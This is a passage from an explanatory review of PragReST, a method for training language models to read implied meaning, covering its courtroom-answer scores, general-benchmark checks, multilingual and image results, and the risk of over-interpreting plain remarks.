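| Score | Between people | Average model | Qwen3-8B, original | Qwen3-8B, PragReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of an answer | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.132 | 0.051 |
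| Cost of an answer | 0.66 | 0.13 | −0.001 | 0.013 |
| Running balance | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.149 | 0.179 |

Park and colleagues emphasise the cost score because it rose for both model sizes. For Qwen3-14B it rose from 0.047 to 0.062. But the score typically varied by 0.03 between runs for the smaller model and by 0.06 or more for the larger one, so increases of about 0.015 could easily be due to chance. Both trained models also still scored far below people. The largest change in the table is the smaller model's decline at recognising benefits. The larger model improved on benefits, and its running balance barely changed.

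The examples are more encouraging than the scores. In one, a lawyer asks a witness whether the defendant spoke voluntarily in a taped interview without a lawyer present, and the witness answers "Yes." The original model treats this answer as good for the witness's side because it is clear and responsive. PragReST classifies it as conceding what the questioner wanted. Park and colleagues drew such examples from exchanges where the trained model matched human judgements and the original did not, so they don't show how often the trained model did worse than the original.

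Reasoning can itself cause errors in this setting. Zheng and colleagues found that reasoning models were worse than comparable models without reasoning at recognising when an answer harms the speaker, by 0.10 on average. In one example, an expert witness admits that a court once rejected a line of testimony based on his work. The model's trace first labels the admission harmful, then credits him for adding context, and after several reversals concludes that the answer helped him, wrongly counting his attempt to limit the damage as a benefit.

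A model could consider alternative answers here too. The expert would presumably have said "none" if no court had ever rejected such testimony, so his longer answer suggests a problem. But the model would have to drop the assumption that he is trying to be helpful, and PragReST's script gives it no practice at deciding when to drop it.

### Mathematics and general knowledge

Training a model for one skill can damage others, so Park and colleagues checked for damage with four tests. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, MATH-500 and AIME 2025 contain mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA measures whether a model prefers true statements to common misconceptions.

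| Test | 8B, original | 8B, PragReST | 14B, original | 14B, PragReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 71.6 | 70.7 | 72.9 | 75.1 |
| MATH-500, eight tries | 97.4 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 97.2 |
| AIME 2025, eight tries | 80.0 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 55.3 | 55.2 | 55.8 | 56.0 |

These results don't suggest that the training did serious damage. On MMLU-Pro, one model's score rose and the other's fell, but the researchers used only a tenth of the questions, so both changes are small enough that they could be due to chance. On MATH-500, the trained models solved one or two fewer of the 500 problems.

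The mathematics results are weaker evidence of everyday reliability because they measure coverage, the share of problems that the model answers correctly at least once in eight tries. A model could become much less consistent without its score falling.

These tests also cover abilities that pragmatic training is unlikely to harm. A model that has learned to look beyond the literal words is more likely to go wrong when a user means exactly what they say. If someone asks it to delete some of the files in a folder, it should not infer a complaint that the folder is untidy. Tests of following plain instructions would better detect this side effect.

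### Other languages and images

All the tests of PragReST described here are in English, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the method works in other languages or cultures. The comparison in the script depends on knowing what a speaker would normally say, and this varies. Where people usually make requests directly, a listener can infer more from a speaker not doing so than where hints are customary. A model that applied English expectations to another language could therefore choose a grammatical alternative and still draw the wrong conclusion.

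Some evidence suggests that the literal default extends beyond English. Kou and colleagues had Qwen3-32B translate 160 items with "some" and "or" into German and Chinese. Thinking reduced Qwen3-8B's pragmatic readings by 37.9 points in German and 17.1 in Chinese, compared with 39.2 for the English originals. The Chinese result is shaky, because 3 of the 20 translations that people checked had errors in the meaning or the key word. Kou and colleagues also cite work on Korean by Dojun Park and others, who found in 2024 that step-by-step reasoning encouraged literal interpretations. These studies did not test whether PragReST reduces the problem in other languages.

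Models can make a similar mistake with images by describing a picture instead of explaining why someone posted it. *Beyond the Literal* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cheerful cartoon dog captioned "another great Monday". A literal answer describes a happy dog, but the person who posted the picture is complaining about work.

Their training method resembles PragReST in several ways. The model writes its own training answers with help it will not have later, in this case other users' comments on the post. It learns to describe the literal content, reason about the purpose, and then state the author's intent. Reinforcement learning rewards final answers close to the reference and penalises those close to the model's own literal description.

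Zhao and colleagues scored answers by how much their wording overlapped with reference explanations. On Reddit posts, the full method raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 16.0% to 32.8%, compared with 44.9% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Removing only the penalty for literal answers lowered the trained model's score to 29.5%. On posts whose intended meaning was furthest from their literal content, removing the penalty lowered the score from 31.6% to 23.8%.

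This shows that contrasting an answer with the literal reading can help in another medium. It does not test PragReST's central idea, because the model does not reason about what else the author could have posted. The data are mostly English and reflect Western internet culture.

### When the alternative is wrong

The same experiment shows that a correction for literal reading can be too strong. Zhao and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty and got the best results from moderate values. With a weak penalty the model still described pictures, and with a strong one it became "contrarian rather than pragmatic". An author's meaning often overlaps with the post's literal content, so moving an answer further from the literal reading does not necessarily improve it.

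PragReST has no such penalty, but its practice questions and script encourage the model to look for meaning beyond the literal words. A model can nearly always generate an alternative, even when the speaker meant only what they said.

In the DRInQ tests, an older sibling asks a younger one, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" A model could reason that someone who only wanted to help would have said "Let me take a bag," so the question must be a comment on the younger one's weakness. This reasoning follows the script's pattern, but its first step is wrong, because people who want to help often ask exactly that question.

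A Rational Speech Acts calculation would expose the mistake. If people offering help and people making an insult would each use this question half the time, hearing it should not change the listener's beliefs. An offer of help was much more likely to begin with, so it should remain much more likely, even if the listener thinks of another way to offer help.

Park and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest adding a stronger check than the self-judge on whether the context supports an alternative.

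The error counts do not show whether PragReST makes over-reading worse. Unsupported inferences make up a larger share of the remaining errors because they did not fall while total errors did. But most PragMega items require more than a literal reading, so a model has few chances to over-interpret a plain remark.

DRInQ would be a better test, because it includes plain offers and requests. Kou and colleagues' scenarios about speakers' knowledge would also help. A model that had learned to prefer implied meanings, rather than to reason about speakers, would infer "not all" from "some" even when the speaker was not in a position to know.
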